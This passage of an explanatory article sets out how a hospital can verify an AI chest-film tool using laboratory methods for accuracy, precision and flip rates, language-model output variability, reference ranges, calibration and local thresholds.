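For the invented tool at its claimed figures, the net benefit is 720 − 1,960 × 0.25 = 230. The tool is worth as much as one that finds 230 collapses without any false alarms. At the same specificity, the net benefit would fall to zero at a sensitivity of 61%, and below that the hospital would be better off without the tool. If the hospital thinks only a net benefit of at least 150 justifies the licence fee and disruption, the minimum sensitivity is 80%.

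The result depends heavily on the threshold, so analysts plot the net benefit over a range of thresholds. The break-even sensitivity is 27% if radiologists would act on a 10% chance, but 82% if they require a 25% chance. A department that disagrees about the threshold can use the curve to see whether the disagreement affects the decision.

This calculation can also show that a tool could meet both minimums and still do more harm than good. A tool with exactly 80% sensitivity and 93% specificity would find 640 collapses a year and raise 2,744 false alarms. At the 20% threshold its net benefit is −46, so the hospital would have agreed to accept a tool that fails by the hospital's own standards. The hospital could decide that finding a real collapse is worth more than four false alarms, or it could raise the minimum specificity to 94%. Raising the minimum would require a much larger test, because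 separating 94% from the claimed 95% takes about 3,300 films without a collapse instead of 910.

### CLSI's 50 and 50, and smaller samples

The best-known laboratory standard for yes-or-no tests is CLSI's EP12. Serdar and colleagues report that it recommends at least 50 positive and 50 negative samples, with a fifth of each group close to the test's cut-off. Their paper predates the current edition, *Evaluation of Qualitative, Binary Output Examination Performance* (Budd and De Vore, 2023), which replaced the 2008 version and added protocols for developers as well as users. The standard doesn't cover tests with more than two possible results, so it wouldn't directly fit software that rates slides as low, medium or high.

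Fifty positive cases are a reasonable minimum for detecting a badly underperforming tool. If a tool's true sensitivity is 90%, a sample of that size can usually show that its sensitivity is above 75%, but will show that it is above 80% only 62% of the time.

Fifty negatives are much less adequate for a rare condition. If the tool is right on 48 of them, the 95% interval for specificity runs from 87% to 99%. At the invented hospital, that could mean about 430 to 5,300 false alarms a year. An equal split suits a laboratory that has to obtain both kinds of sample, but a hospital has 49 films without a collapse for every film with one, and most of the films without a collapse are easy to label.

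Many laboratories use far fewer samples:

| Guidance | Smallest recommended sample | What it can show about a claim of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| COLA | 2 positives and 2 negatives, all correct | A tool with true sensitivity 75% gets both positives right 56% of the time |
| American Society for Microbiology | 20 samples, positives and negatives combined | With 10 positives, 9 correct gives an interval of 60% to 98% |
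| Cumitech 31A | 10 positives and 10 negatives | Even 10 of 10 gives an interval of 72% to 100% |
| EP12 | 50 positives and 50 negatives | 45 of 50 gives an interval of 79% to 96% |

The first row comes from COLA's *Verifying Performance Specifications* (2021), a guide from an organisation that accredits laboratories. It calls for staff to run each sample in duplicate on two days, and adds that more samples give more confidence. The repeats can reveal an unreliable instrument or operator, but they add no evidence about accuracy if the software always gives the same answer for the same film.

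The second row is from the American Society for Microbiology's *Planning a Method Verification Study in Clinical Microbiology Labs* (2022), which lets the laboratory director either adopt the manufacturer's claim as the pass mark or choose another. Another weakness is that it combines positives and negatives into one percentage, so good results on one can hide poor results on the other. The third row is from a microbiology guideline cited by Serdar and colleagues. It calls for ten samples of each kind to verify a test but 100 of each to validate one, so ten were evidently not considered enough to establish a test's accuracy.

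Even guidance that adopts the minimum rule can recommend too few cases. Eurachem's *Performance Assessment of Binary Output Examinations in Medical Laboratories*, a 2025 leaflet from a European network of analytical laboratories, tells laboratories to set a target for the lower 95% confidence limit. It then suggests a minimum of ten samples for evaluating a sensitivity of 90%. With nine of ten correct, the lower limit is 60%, so a laboratory could pass only by setting a very low target. The leaflet's example uses a target of 50%.

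Such small samples are easier to defend for laboratory tests because the accuracy of these tests depends less on which patients are tested. A laboratory can therefore rely more on the manufacturer's larger study.

### When the result is borderline

Suppose the invented hospital tests the tool on 82 collapsed lungs and it finds 70, or 85%. The tool passes the claim rule, which requires 69, but fails the minimum rule, which requires 72. The 95% interval, 76% to 91%, includes both the vendor's claim and values that the hospital would find unacceptable. Eurachem calls a result whose interval straddles the target "partially compliant". "Not yet shown to be adequate" would be clearer, and the tool should stay off until the hospital has better evidence.

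Retesting a tool after it fails raises the risk of accepting one that isn't sensitive enough. If a tool's true sensitivity is exactly 80%, it has a 4.6% chance of passing on 82 films. If the hospital keeps drawing new samples until the tool passes, the chance rises to 13% after three attempts and 21% after five. The risk is far higher under the claim rule with 20 films, where a tool with a true sensitivity of 75% has an 80% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Adding films to the original sample and recalculating after each batch also raises the risk, but by less.

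Some routine laboratory advice comes close to this. If repeated measurements vary slightly too much, COLA tells staff on its form to run the test for several more days and recalculate. Nobody extends a test that has just passed, so the extra days can turn a fail into a pass by chance but can't turn a pass into a fail.

The hospital can safely allow for a second test if it says so in the plan and makes each test stricter. Lowering the error rate for each test from 5% to 2.5% raises the pass mark on 82 films from 72 to 73. A tool at the 80% minimum then has a 4.5% chance of passing either the first test or a second one on new films, while a tool at 90% has a 91% chance. More efficient sequential designs exist, but this one needs no special software.

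If the plan doesn't provide for a second test, the hospital should report the first result unchanged and treat any further testing as a new study. The new study needs new films, its own sample size and a pass mark fixed in advance. The hospital can collect the films during a silent run while it discusses a longer trial period with the vendor.

Repeating the test is easier to justify when staff find a specific fault, such as the wrong threshold in the settings or images that reached the software in a damaged format. They should correct the fault, keep the first result on file and test on different films. COLA suggests checking whether staff had enough training before repeating a failed test. The hospital may also look for errors in the reference answers, as long as it doesn't recheck only the 12 misses.

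The hospital shouldn't lower the minimum to 75% after seeing the result, even though 70 of 82 would then pass. Korevaar and colleagues accept that a tool may fail because the sample was too small or the minimum too strict, and that it might still be useful in another role. Each of these is a reason to plan another study. In the sore-throat research they describe, one prediction rule scored above the 85% minimum for both sensitivity and specificity, but its confidence intervals extended below it. The researchers judged the rule insufficient and said a larger sample would have to confirm their results.

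## Precision: whether the same input gets the same answer

An accuracy test usually records one answer per film. If the tool could have answered differently on another run, a correct answer in the test doesn't guarantee a correct one for the same film in use. Laboratories therefore also check precision, the agreement between repeated results. (In machine learning, "precision" usually means positive predictive value.)

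### Five measurements a day for five days

The usual laboratory protocol is CLSI's EP15-A3, which Carey, Durham and colleagues (2014) set out in *User Verification of Precision and Estimation of Bias*. A laboratory measures each of two or more materials, such as patient samples, five times a day for five days. CLSI's *User Verification of Precision Implementation Guide* adds that the days needn't be consecutive. *Verification of fCAL turbo Buhlmann reagent for determining serum calprotectin* describes a laboratory that did this with two patients' samples to test a manufacturer's claim that results for an inflammation marker vary by no more than 10%.

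Suppose the invented hospital's tool also estimates the size of a collapse as a percentage of the lung, and the vendor claims a repeatability of 2 percentage points. That figure is a standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of repeated results from their mean. The hospital X-rays a dummy chest with a simulated 30% collapse five times a day for five days. A second dummy with a smaller collapse would serve as the second material.

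An analysis of variance then separates the variation within a day's run from the variation between runs. With five results a day, the calculation is short:

within-run variance = average of the five daily variances

between-run variance = variance of the five daily means − within-run variance / 5

The subtraction removes the differences that chance alone would produce between daily means. If the daily variances average 4 and the variance of the daily means is 9.8, the within-run standard deviation is 2 points and the between-run standard deviation is 3. The total standard deviation is √(4 + 9), or 3.6 points. A hospital that took all 25 X-rays in one afternoon would have measured 2 points and missed the larger between-run component, which might come from radiographers positioning the dummy differently.

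### The verification limit

The laboratory compares its standard deviations with the claimed ones, and again has to allow for chance. Carey (2015), in *What's New in CLSI EP15-A3*, points out that a method exactly as precise as claimed would exceed the claimed figure in about half of all experiments. EP15 therefore sets a verification limit above the claim:

verification limit = claimed standard deviation × √(95th percentile of chi-squared / degrees of freedom)

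The chi-squared distribution describes how far a measured variance strays from the true one by chance. Its degrees of freedom are the number of independent pieces of information about the variation. For repeatability, that is 25 measurements minus five daily means, or 20. The 95th percentile with 20 degrees of freedom is 31.4, so the limit for the invented tool is 2 × √(31.4 / 20), or 2.5 points.

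A tool that meets its claim of 2 points has a 5% chance of exceeding this limit. But a tool whose true figure is 3 points passes about 17% of the time, and one at 2.4 points passes 65% of the time. Carey and Durham's group acknowledge that the protocol has "relatively weak power to reject precision claims". If the hospital can't tolerate 3 points, it should reverse the burden of proof, as with accuracy, and require a result of 2.2 points or less. A tool at 3 points would then pass only 5% of the time, and one at 2 points about 78%.

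A 2021 study calculated false acceptance and false rejection for many versions of this experiment. It found that the limit keeps false rejection at 5% but greatly increases false acceptance, especially for variation between days. Five days provide only about three degrees of freedom for that component. With one material, a method whose between-day variation was 1.5 times the claimed figure would pass 68% of the time. Testing three materials reduced this to 49%. (Both figures assume that the claimed between-day standard deviation is 1.5 times the within-run one.)

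The study recommends devoting the most measurements to whichever component of variation is largest, usually the variation between days. With a fixed total of 20 measurements of one material, switching from four measurements a day for five days to two a day for ten days lowers the chance of missing excess between-day variation from about two-thirds to just over half, but raises the chance of missing an equally large excess within runs from 25% to 38%.

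### Bias from the same measurements

If the true value is known, the laboratory can also use the 25 results to estimate bias, the gap between the average result and the true value. If the tool's average for the 30% dummy is 33%, the estimated bias is 3 percentage points. EP15 puts a verification interval around the true value. The interval's width depends on how much the results vary and how certain the true value is. An average outside the interval is evidence of real bias, and the laboratory then decides whether the bias is small enough to accept.

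With the figures above, and treating the 30% as exact, the standard error of the average is √(9.8 / 5), or 1.4 points. The interval runs from about 26% to 34%, so the 3-point bias isn't statistically significant. If the tool had varied by 2 points within days and not at all between them, the interval would have been 29% to 31%, and the same bias would have been significant. *Verification of quantitative analytical methods in medical laboratories* criticises the protocol because scattered results widen the interval, so an average can fall inside it without being close to the truth. The hospital should judge the size of the estimated bias whether or not it is significant.

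### What to repeat when the instrument is software

A cholesterol analyser physically measures the sample each time, whereas image software can process the same stored file repeatedly. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (Suzuki, 2026) cites the FDA's definition of a "locked" algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input. If the size tool is locked and the hospital runs one file through it 25 times, the standard deviation will be zero. The tool's answer may still change when a radiographer takes another X-ray of the same patient, because the patient may have breathed in less deeply or turned slightly.

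The hospital can't X-ray a patient 25 times, but it can use pairs of films taken minutes apart. It then calculates the standard deviation by dividing the sum of the squared differences by twice the number of pairs and taking the square root. Twenty pairs give 20 degrees of freedom, so the limit is again 2.5 points. Extra X-rays for a software test would be hard to justify. The archive will contain some repeats, but radiographers often took them because the first film was poor, so these pairs may overstate the normal variation. Using a dummy avoids exposing patients to radiation but doesn't represent their variety.

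| What the tester repeats | What can differ | What the variation measures |
|---|---|---|
| One stored input, within an hour | Random sampling, server load | The software's own variation |
| The same input on different days | Also hardware and unannounced updates | Variation between days |
| A new image of the same patient | Position, breathing, exposure | Imaging and software together |
| The same request in different words | Wording, order of the information | Sensitivity to wording |

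Moving the patient to a different X-ray machine adds another source, which belongs with the checks on local inputs.

These tests should stay separate, because each problem has a different remedy. FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices puts repeated runs, paraphrases, input order and long conversations into a single element of its proposed testing, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). A hospital couldn't tell from one combined figure whether to change the server settings or give staff fixed wording. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured exact repeats and altered prompts separately, at the most deterministic setting. On average, 24% of gpt-4o-mini's outputs were distinct when the researchers repeated a prompt exactly, compared with 57% when they altered it.

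### Flip rates for yes-or-no answers

A standard deviation is awkward for a tool that only flags films or leaves them alone. The flip rate is easier to interpret: it is the share of pairs of runs, on the same input, that give different answers. If the tool flags a film in *k* of *R* runs:

flip rate = k × (R − k) / (R × (R − 1) / 2)

If the tool flags a film in four of five runs, four of the ten pairs of runs disagree, so the film's flip rate is 40%. The tester averages the flip rates over all the inputs. A film that the tool flags in 90% of runs has an expected flip rate of 18%, however many times the hospital runs it.

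Counting the inputs whose answer changes at least once is more common, but the results are harder to compare. The answer for the same film has an 18% chance of changing at least once in two runs, 41% in five and 65% in ten, so a tester who does more runs would get a worse result for the same tool. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for this reason.

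Flips are most common in borderline cases. Suppose the hospital drains any collapse that the size tool measures above 20%. With a standard deviation of 3 points between repeat films, a true 22% collapse would be measured below 20% about a quarter of the time, and the decision would flip on 38% of pairs. A 40% collapse would almost never flip. The average flip rate therefore depends on how many borderline cases the test contains, so a hospital that wants a figure for routine use should draw its films at random.

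### How many inputs and repeats

Running many inputs twice gives a better estimate of the average flip rate than running a few inputs many times. If one input gets the same answer five times, each run could still have up to a 45% chance of giving a different answer, as Suzuki notes. But if the hypothetical hospital runs 300 randomly drawn films twice, on different days, and no answer changes, the flip rate is probably below 1% (the upper 95% confidence limit).

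The hospital also needs an acceptance criterion. If it wants to rule out a flip rate of 2%, it can allow at most one change among the 300 films. A tool that flips on 2% of pairs has about a 2% chance of passing, while one that flips on 0.1% has a 96% chance. At 40,000 films a year, a 2% flip rate means about 800 films could get a different answer on a second run.

More repeats help identify unstable cases. The hospital could run the 30 films closest to the flagging threshold ten times each and report those results separately. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, show the danger of using too few cases. They measured a flip rate of 13.6% for a clinical agent on four invented patients, but 8.7% on 16 patients with ten runs each. The 95% interval for the larger test was still wide, from 5.6% to 11.7%. All the variation came from 21 of the 96 combinations of patient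 and decision.

### Why language models vary

A language model builds its answer by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of one, from a list of candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable candidate, so the same prompt should in principle produce the same answer.

The same input often gets different answers because computers round as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the result. To three significant figures, adding 0.4 to 100 twice leaves 100, but adding the two 0.4s together first gives 101. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains, the size of the batch changes the order of the additions. Tiny differences can change which of two almost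 equally likely words the model picks, and everything after that word may change. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. With calculations designed to be unaffected by batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

### Measured variation in 2026

Suzuki tested seven commercial models in October 2026, each through two routes, such as the developer's own service and a cloud company's. The models had to judge whether documents for blood glucose meters met a requirement and quote their evidence. Each of the 14 combinations of model and route received the same 70 prompts five times a day on two days. Every combination returned differing outputs for at least one repeated prompt. The table shows some of the first day's results.

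| Model and route | Prompts with a changed verdict, of 70 | Prompts with different passages cited | Flip rate of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.8-flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| claude-haiku-4-5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| claude-haiku-4-5, Claude API | 4 | 11 | 3.4% |
| gpt-6-astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 4.6% |
| claude-opus-5-5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 8.1% |
| gpt-6-luna, Azure OpenAI | 18 | 25 | 13.7% |

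The quotations the AI gave as evidence changed more often than its verdicts, which matters if staff check its work by reading them. The same model could also be more consistent through one route than another. The difference between routes in claude-haiku-4-5's verdicts could be chance, but its full output varied on 31 prompts through one route and two through the other.

Within each day, gemini-3.8-flash gave each input the same verdict every time, but one or two verdicts, depending on the route, had changed by the next day. A one-day test would have missed this. Buyers also had little control over the variation, because eight of the 14 combinations rejected temperature 0 and four accepted the setting but ignored it.

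An organisation that runs a model on its own server can control more of what makes answers vary. Suzuki ran Gemma 4 31B with batch-independent calculations, and the same prompt always gave the same output across 700 outputs over two days. With that feature off and eight streams of requests arriving at once, the output changed on 58 of the 70 prompts and the verdict changed on five. The feature made the run 18% slower. Even with it on, moving the whole document-checking system to another model of graphics processor changed 34 of 776 verdicts, so a deployer should record the hardware along with the software version. Suzuki works for a company that sells this system and has an interest in showing that the alternatives give inconsistent answers, but the size of the variation fits other results.

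*Instability Floors* reports flip rates of 2.5% to 23.7% for six models that made decisions about invented patients, such as whether to admit them. Neither the vendor nor the model's size predicted the rate. For claude-haiku-4-5, the rate was lowest (2.2%) for moving a patient to intensive care and highest (17.9%) for urging caution with controlled drugs. The researchers gave the model no criteria for caution, so an unclear question may have caused some of that variation. At temperature 0, three of the four models that ran on the researchers' own computer stopped changing their answers, and the fourth model's flip rate fell from 23.8% to 2.7%. A separate model on a commercial server still had a flip rate of 2.3% at that setting.

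An AI agent can get the same score on every run while taking different actions. *Same Patient, Different Order* tested agents that placed orders in a simulated hospital record system, repeating each task five times. With Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 0.7, the orders differed between runs in all 43 tasks where it placed any. In 26 of them, it placed an order on some runs and none on others. In 22 of the 43, all five runs failed the benchmark, so the score didn't show that the orders differed. These were small models with compressed weights, and the rates may not apply to larger ones. Still, a hospital testing an agent should compare its orders across runs as well as its scores.

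Scoring can also introduce variation. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often AI judges changed their preference between two answers when asked again. The average was about 14%, and one judge reached 56% on one question. If a hospital uses a language model to mark free-text answers, it should measure how often the model changes its marks on identical answers before attributing the variation to the product.

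### Repeatable and wrong

A tool can give the same answer every time and still be inaccurate. A collapsed-lung tool that never flagged anything would have a flip rate of zero and miss all 800 of the invented hospital's cases. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) includes a less extreme example, a model called Luna Decisions that gave identical valid answers in all three runs. It scored 89.08% each time and got the same questions wrong.

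Poor repeatability shows that a tool makes errors. If a case has one correct answer and two runs disagree, at least one run is wrong, so the average error rate must be at least half the flip rate. The 13.7% flip rate in Suzuki's table means that at least about 7% of those verdicts were wrong, though nobody had checked them against reference answers. This reasoning doesn't apply where several answers are acceptable, as with some treatment decisions.

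Reducing variation doesn't necessarily reduce errors. Bellibatlu's group ran claude-haiku-4-5 five times per decision and took the majority answer, which cut the model's flip rate from 8.7% to 5.3%. Voting improves accuracy on cases the model usually gets right but lowers it on cases the model usually gets wrong. If the model gets a case right on 40% of single runs, a majority vote of five will be right only 32% of the time. A hospital that adds voting or lowers the temperature has changed the system and needs to repeat the accuracy test with the new setting.

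## Reference ranges: whether thresholds and inputs fit the local population

A tool that gives repeatable results may still use the wrong threshold between normal and abnormal for a hospital's patients. Laboratories have the same problem with reference intervals, which should cover 95% of healthy people. The usual check of a manufacturer's interval requires only 20 people.

### The 20-person test

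The test comes from CLSI guideline EP28-A3c, Horowitz's *Defining, Establishing, and Verifying Reference Intervals in the Clinical Laboratory* (2010, reaffirmed 2020). The guideline recommends measuring at least 120 healthy people to establish a new interval. If 120 results are ranked from lowest to highest, the third lowest and third highest are the limits.

Few laboratories can recruit 120 healthy people for every test they run. LaValley and Graff (2022) explain that most adopt an existing interval and check it on 20 healthy local people for each sex or age group. The interval passes if at most two of the 20 results fall outside it, and fails if five or more do. If three or four fall outside, the laboratory tests another 20 people, and the interval passes if at most two of the new results fall outside.

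If the interval is correct, each healthy person has a 5% chance of falling outside it. The chance of at most two in 20 is then 92.5%, and the chance of three or four is 7.3%. Allowing for the repeat:

chance of passing = 0.925 + 0.073 × 0.925 = 0.992

| Share of healthy local people inside the interval | Passes if no repeat is allowed | Passes with the repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 99.8% (too wide) | 100% | 100% |
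| 95% (correct) | 92.5% | 99.2% |
| 90% | 67.7% | 86.6% |
| 80% (too narrow) | 20.6% | 29.3% |

The middle column matches CLSI's free implementation guide, whose flowchart has no repeat test. Without the repeat, fewer narrow intervals pass, but an interval that wrongly labels 20% of healthy people as abnormal still has a one in five chance of passing.

Neither version of the test can reject an interval that is too wide, because it only counts results outside the limits. Such an interval may make a sick patient's result look normal. Staff can partly guard against this by checking where the 20 results lie. If they are all close to the middle or clustered near one limit, the interval deserves a closer look even though it passed.

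### The same test on 20 chest films

Suppose the invented hospital uses this method to test its tool on 20 films without a collapsed lung. The vendor claims 95% specificity, which means a false-alarm rate of 5%, so the probabilities are the same as for the reference interval. A tool that meets the claim would pass 99.2% of the time. A tool with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would pass 29.3% of the time, and it would raise 7,840 false alarms a year instead of 1,960.

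Testing more films makes the check more reliable. With 200 films and a limit of 15 flags, a tool that meets the claim fails the check about 4% of the time. A tool that flags 10% of films passes about 14% of the time, and one that flags 20% almost never passes.

But even a larger sample of films without a collapse can't show how many collapses the tool misses. If local films tend to score lower than the vendor's did, the threshold is too high for the hospital, and the tool will raise few false alarms but miss many collapses.

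### Checking an interval against routine results

Laboratories already hold thousands of routine results, most of them from people without the disease in question. Statistical software can estimate the healthy range from this mixture, so laboratories don't have to recruit volunteers. A 2025 study introduced VeRUS (verification of reference intervals based on the uncertainty of sampling), a method that uses this estimate.

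VeRUS compares the manufacturer's reference interval with one estimated from the laboratory's own results. It puts a margin about as wide as the uncertainty in a study of 120 people around each limit of both intervals. For haemoglobin, with limits of 12 and 16 grams per decilitre, the margins run from 11.7 to 12.4 and from 15.5 to 16.5. The manufacturer's interval passes if its margins overlap the local ones at both ends. The margins don't shrink as data accumulate. If they did, a laboratory with 100,000 results would reject intervals over differences too small to affect any patient.

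The study used simulated results for nine blood tests to compare VeRUS with the 20-person test and with equivalence limits. Equivalence limits are an older method for routine data that bases its margins on how much measurement error is tolerable.

| Manufacturer's interval | Accepted by the 20-person test | Accepted by equivalence limits (average) | Accepted by VeRUS (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
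| Too narrow (covers 80%) | 29.3% | 21.7% | 7.2% |
| Correct (covers 95%) | 99.2% | 94.3% | 98.2% |
| Too wide (covers 99.8%) | 100% | 10.8% | 4.2% |

The average acceptance rate for equivalence limits is misleading because the narrow interval passed 99.7% of the time for calcium but almost never for most other substances. Acceptance rates for narrow intervals were more consistent with VeRUS, ranging from 3% to 18%.

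These results may be somewhat optimistic. Every simulated data set had at least 1,000 results, with no more than 20% from sick patients, and real hospital data can be messier. Roche Diagnostics funded the work and employs five of its seven authors. The advantage with wide intervals should still hold in practice, because the 20-person test cannot reject them.

### What unlabelled scores can show

An AI buyer can use routine data in a similar way. At the invented hospital, 98% of films show no collapsed lung, so unlabelled films' scores mostly show how the tool handles films without one. If the tool performs as claimed, it will flag 6.7% of all films, or about 100 of the 1,500 in a two-week silent run. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, it would flag about 320, a difference the hospital could see without labelling any films.

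The hospital can turn this into an acceptance test. The radiologists' limit of eight false alarms a day is 2,920 a year. Adding the 720 correct flags expected in a year gives 3,640 flags, or 9.1% of films. If the hospital accepts the tool only when it flags 117 or fewer of the 1,500 films, a tool that flags 9.1% of films has about a 4% chance of passing, and one that performs as claimed has a 96% chance.

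The hospital can learn almost nothing about sensitivity from the number of flags. If the tool flags 6.7% of films, it could be finding every collapsed lung with a false-alarm rate of 4.8%, or missing every one with a false-alarm rate of 6.8%. To tell which, the hospital needs films that show a collapsed lung.

A hospital can learn more from the full distribution of scores than from the number of flags, and it can ask the vendor for the median and upper percentiles of the vendor's test scores to compare. But a shift in the scores can have several causes, and only cases with known answers show whether the tool has become less accurate. In the Swiss mammography study by Blum and colleagues, the median score was 3 out of 100 on images from Philips machines, 8 on GE and 10 on Siemens. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and other characteristics. Cancers found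 on Philips images also had a lower median score, 28 compared with 74 and 75 on the other two makes, which makes it less likely that the gap arose because women at the Philips sites were healthier.

In other cases, the scores shift but the tool ranks patients as well as before. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography AI silently at 12 London sites in 2023, using a threshold chosen on 2016 data. In roughly the first two weeks, it flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. Its AUC was 0.98, the same as on the older images, so the high flag rates came from the threshold rather than from worse ranking.

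Scores can rise because a tool has improved. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* found that a new version was better at detecting signs of tuberculosis. It also gave higher scores, so a clinic that kept its old threshold would send many more healthy people for further tests.

### When the tool gives probabilities

Some tools report a probability instead of a flag. Such a tool is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 30% of the films it rates at 30% should show a collapsed lung. A change in prevalence alone can make a tool poorly calibrated.

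Suppose the invented tool gives each film a probability of collapse equal to the rate among similar films in the vendor's test, which was 82% for flagged films and 2.6% for the rest. Over a year at the hospital, these probabilities add up to about 3,150 expected collapses, but only 800 occur. The observed-to-expected ratio is 800 / 3,150, or 0.25, when it should be 1, even though the sensitivity and specificity are exactly as claimed.

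Two other measures come from fitting a line to the results:

log odds of a collapse = intercept + slope × predicted log odds

Perfect calibration gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. In the example, the slope is 1 but the intercept is −2.5, because every prediction is based on the vendor's odds of 1:4 instead of the hospital's 1:49. A film that the tool rates at 20% has a 2% chance of showing a collapse, the same as a film picked at random. The hospital can correct this by dividing the predicted odds by 12.25, after which a flag indicates a 27% chance of a collapse.

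A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have an actual risk of 75%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of 25%. If the two groups are equally large, the errors cancel and the observed-to-expected ratio is 1. A hospital that relies on individual probabilities therefore has to measure the slope too.

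Measuring the slope takes a lot of data. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six models on samples of different sizes and recommended at least 100 patients with the outcome, ideally 200 or more. At the invented hospital, that means 5,000 to 10,000 consecutive films.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, treat such rules as a starting point and prefer to calculate the sample size for each model. Their example is a model that predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate, an outcome that occurs in 43% of them. Estimating the observed-to-expected ratio required 423 patients, and estimating the calibration slope required 949, of whom 408 would deteriorate. They also simulated repeated studies of a perfectly calibrated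 model. The observed risk for the same predicted risk typically varied between studies by 20 to 25 percentage points when 100 patients deteriorated in each study, and by 5 to 15 points when 408 did.

*Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) presents a newer method that allows for uncertainty about how the model will perform. For a COVID-19 model, it gives a sample size of 1,181 patients, similar to the 1,056 from Riley's method. The calibration slope determined both figures.

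The observed-to-expected ratio is cheaper to measure. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, give the formula:

cases needed = (1 − prevalence) / (prevalence × SE²)

SE is the standard error of the ratio's logarithm. For a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 1.25 around a ratio of 1, the standard error must be 0.114, which requires about 3,780 films, 76 of them with a collapse. The films must be unselected, or weighted to match the local mix, because adding extra positives changes the ratio.

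If staff see only flags, the hospital can measure the share of flags that are correct and doesn't need to check the probabilities. Whittle's group suggests a 95% interval no more than ten percentage points wide. If 27% of flags are expected to be correct, that requires about 300 flags, which the tool would produce from 4,500 films. Radiologists would need to check only the 300 flagged films.

### Adjusting the threshold

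If the vendor's threshold doesn't suit local patients, the hospital may be able to change it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a UK breast screening programme in which the vendor's threshold gave a recall rate of 48.3%, and local calibration reduced it to 13.0%. A software upgrade on the mammography machines then roughly tripled the rate, so the programme needed a separate threshold for each software version.

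Blum's team calculated a separate threshold for each type of machine and compared the results with those from a single threshold of 23:

| Machine | Women flagged at 23 | Cancers flagged at 23 | Machine's own threshold | Women flagged at own threshold | Cancers flagged at own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 67 of 74 | 37 | 12.9% | 65 of 74 |
| GE | 22.7% | 19 of 21 | 30 | 17.2% | 19 of 21 |
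| Philips | 5.0% | 23 of 35 | 16 | 8.4% | 27 of 35 |

With separate thresholds, the tool flagged 12.7% of women overall instead of 18.6% and found two more cancers. But on Philips images it still missed eight of 35 cancers, while the radiologists missed two. Changing a threshold can correct for scores that are uniformly too low, but not for scores that rank healthy women above women with cancer. Blum's team considers not using the AI on machines where this happens.

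Separate thresholds could also lead staff to misread scores. A score of 20 would count as suspicious on a Philips image but unremarkable on a Siemens one, and the same radiologist may read both. A hospital could avoid this by showing staff only whether an image was flagged.

The simplest way for the invented hospital to set its own threshold is to sort the scores of films without a collapse and choose the point that 5% of them exceed. With 120 films, six would score above the threshold, and the true false-alarm rate could be from 1.9% to 9.5%, or about 730 to 3,700 false alarms a year. With 980 films, the range narrows to 3.7%–6.4%. The hospital must then measure sensitivity again, because any change that removes false alarms may also remove alarms for real collapses.

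A hospital that changes a tool's threshold needs fresh films to test the new setting. Suppose it lowers the threshold until the tool flags 45 of 50 collapsed lungs. Sensitivity on those films is 90%, but only because the hospital chose the threshold to produce that result. The tool's true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 78% to 95%. A hospital with 200 positive films could use half to choose the threshold and the other half to test it. Blum's study had too few cancers to split this way, so the improvement in the table may be partly due to chance.

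In the London study, Kelly and colleagues raised the threshold after the first two weeks and continued the silent run on another 5,588 women. The share of women flagged fell to 6.7% at one service but only to 10.0% at the other, still more than twice the first reader's 4.7%.

### Which inputs the tool should accept

For an AI system, the equivalent of a laboratory's reportable range is a list of the inputs on which someone has tested it. The invented hospital's list might begin like this:

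| Input (invented example) | Vendor's test | Hospital's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Adults only | Block children's films until tested |
| Machine | Fixed machines | Test bedside films separately |
| Image-processing software | One version | Compare scores after any upgrade |
| Image quality | Both lungs fully visible | Send incomplete films straight to a radiologist |

A vendor's list of supported equipment doesn't guarantee that its software will perform well on every machine listed. The Swiss programme's software was licensed for all three types of machine, including the Philips type, on which it performed badly. An executive of the vendor, iCAD, told the researchers that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Blum's team suspects that this explains the poor result, although differences in image processing or positioning could also have contributed.

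The manufacturer's name may not be specific enough either. In an earlier part of Kelly's study, which used stored images, the AI flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* adds that different software versions on the same equipment can change how an image looks to an AI tool. The hospital should therefore record each machine's model and software version.

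The Digital Pathology Association advises testing slide scanners and algorithms separately. The main practical reason is that when a tool does badly on one machine, the hospital has to find out whether the images or the AI caused the problem. Lead author Nathan Silberman explains in an interview with Allerton (*Is Your Pathology AI Really Ready?*, 2026) that a scanner test covers focus, colour, resolution and compression, while an algorithm test compares the AI's answers with a clinical reference. A single combined test could miss faults in both.

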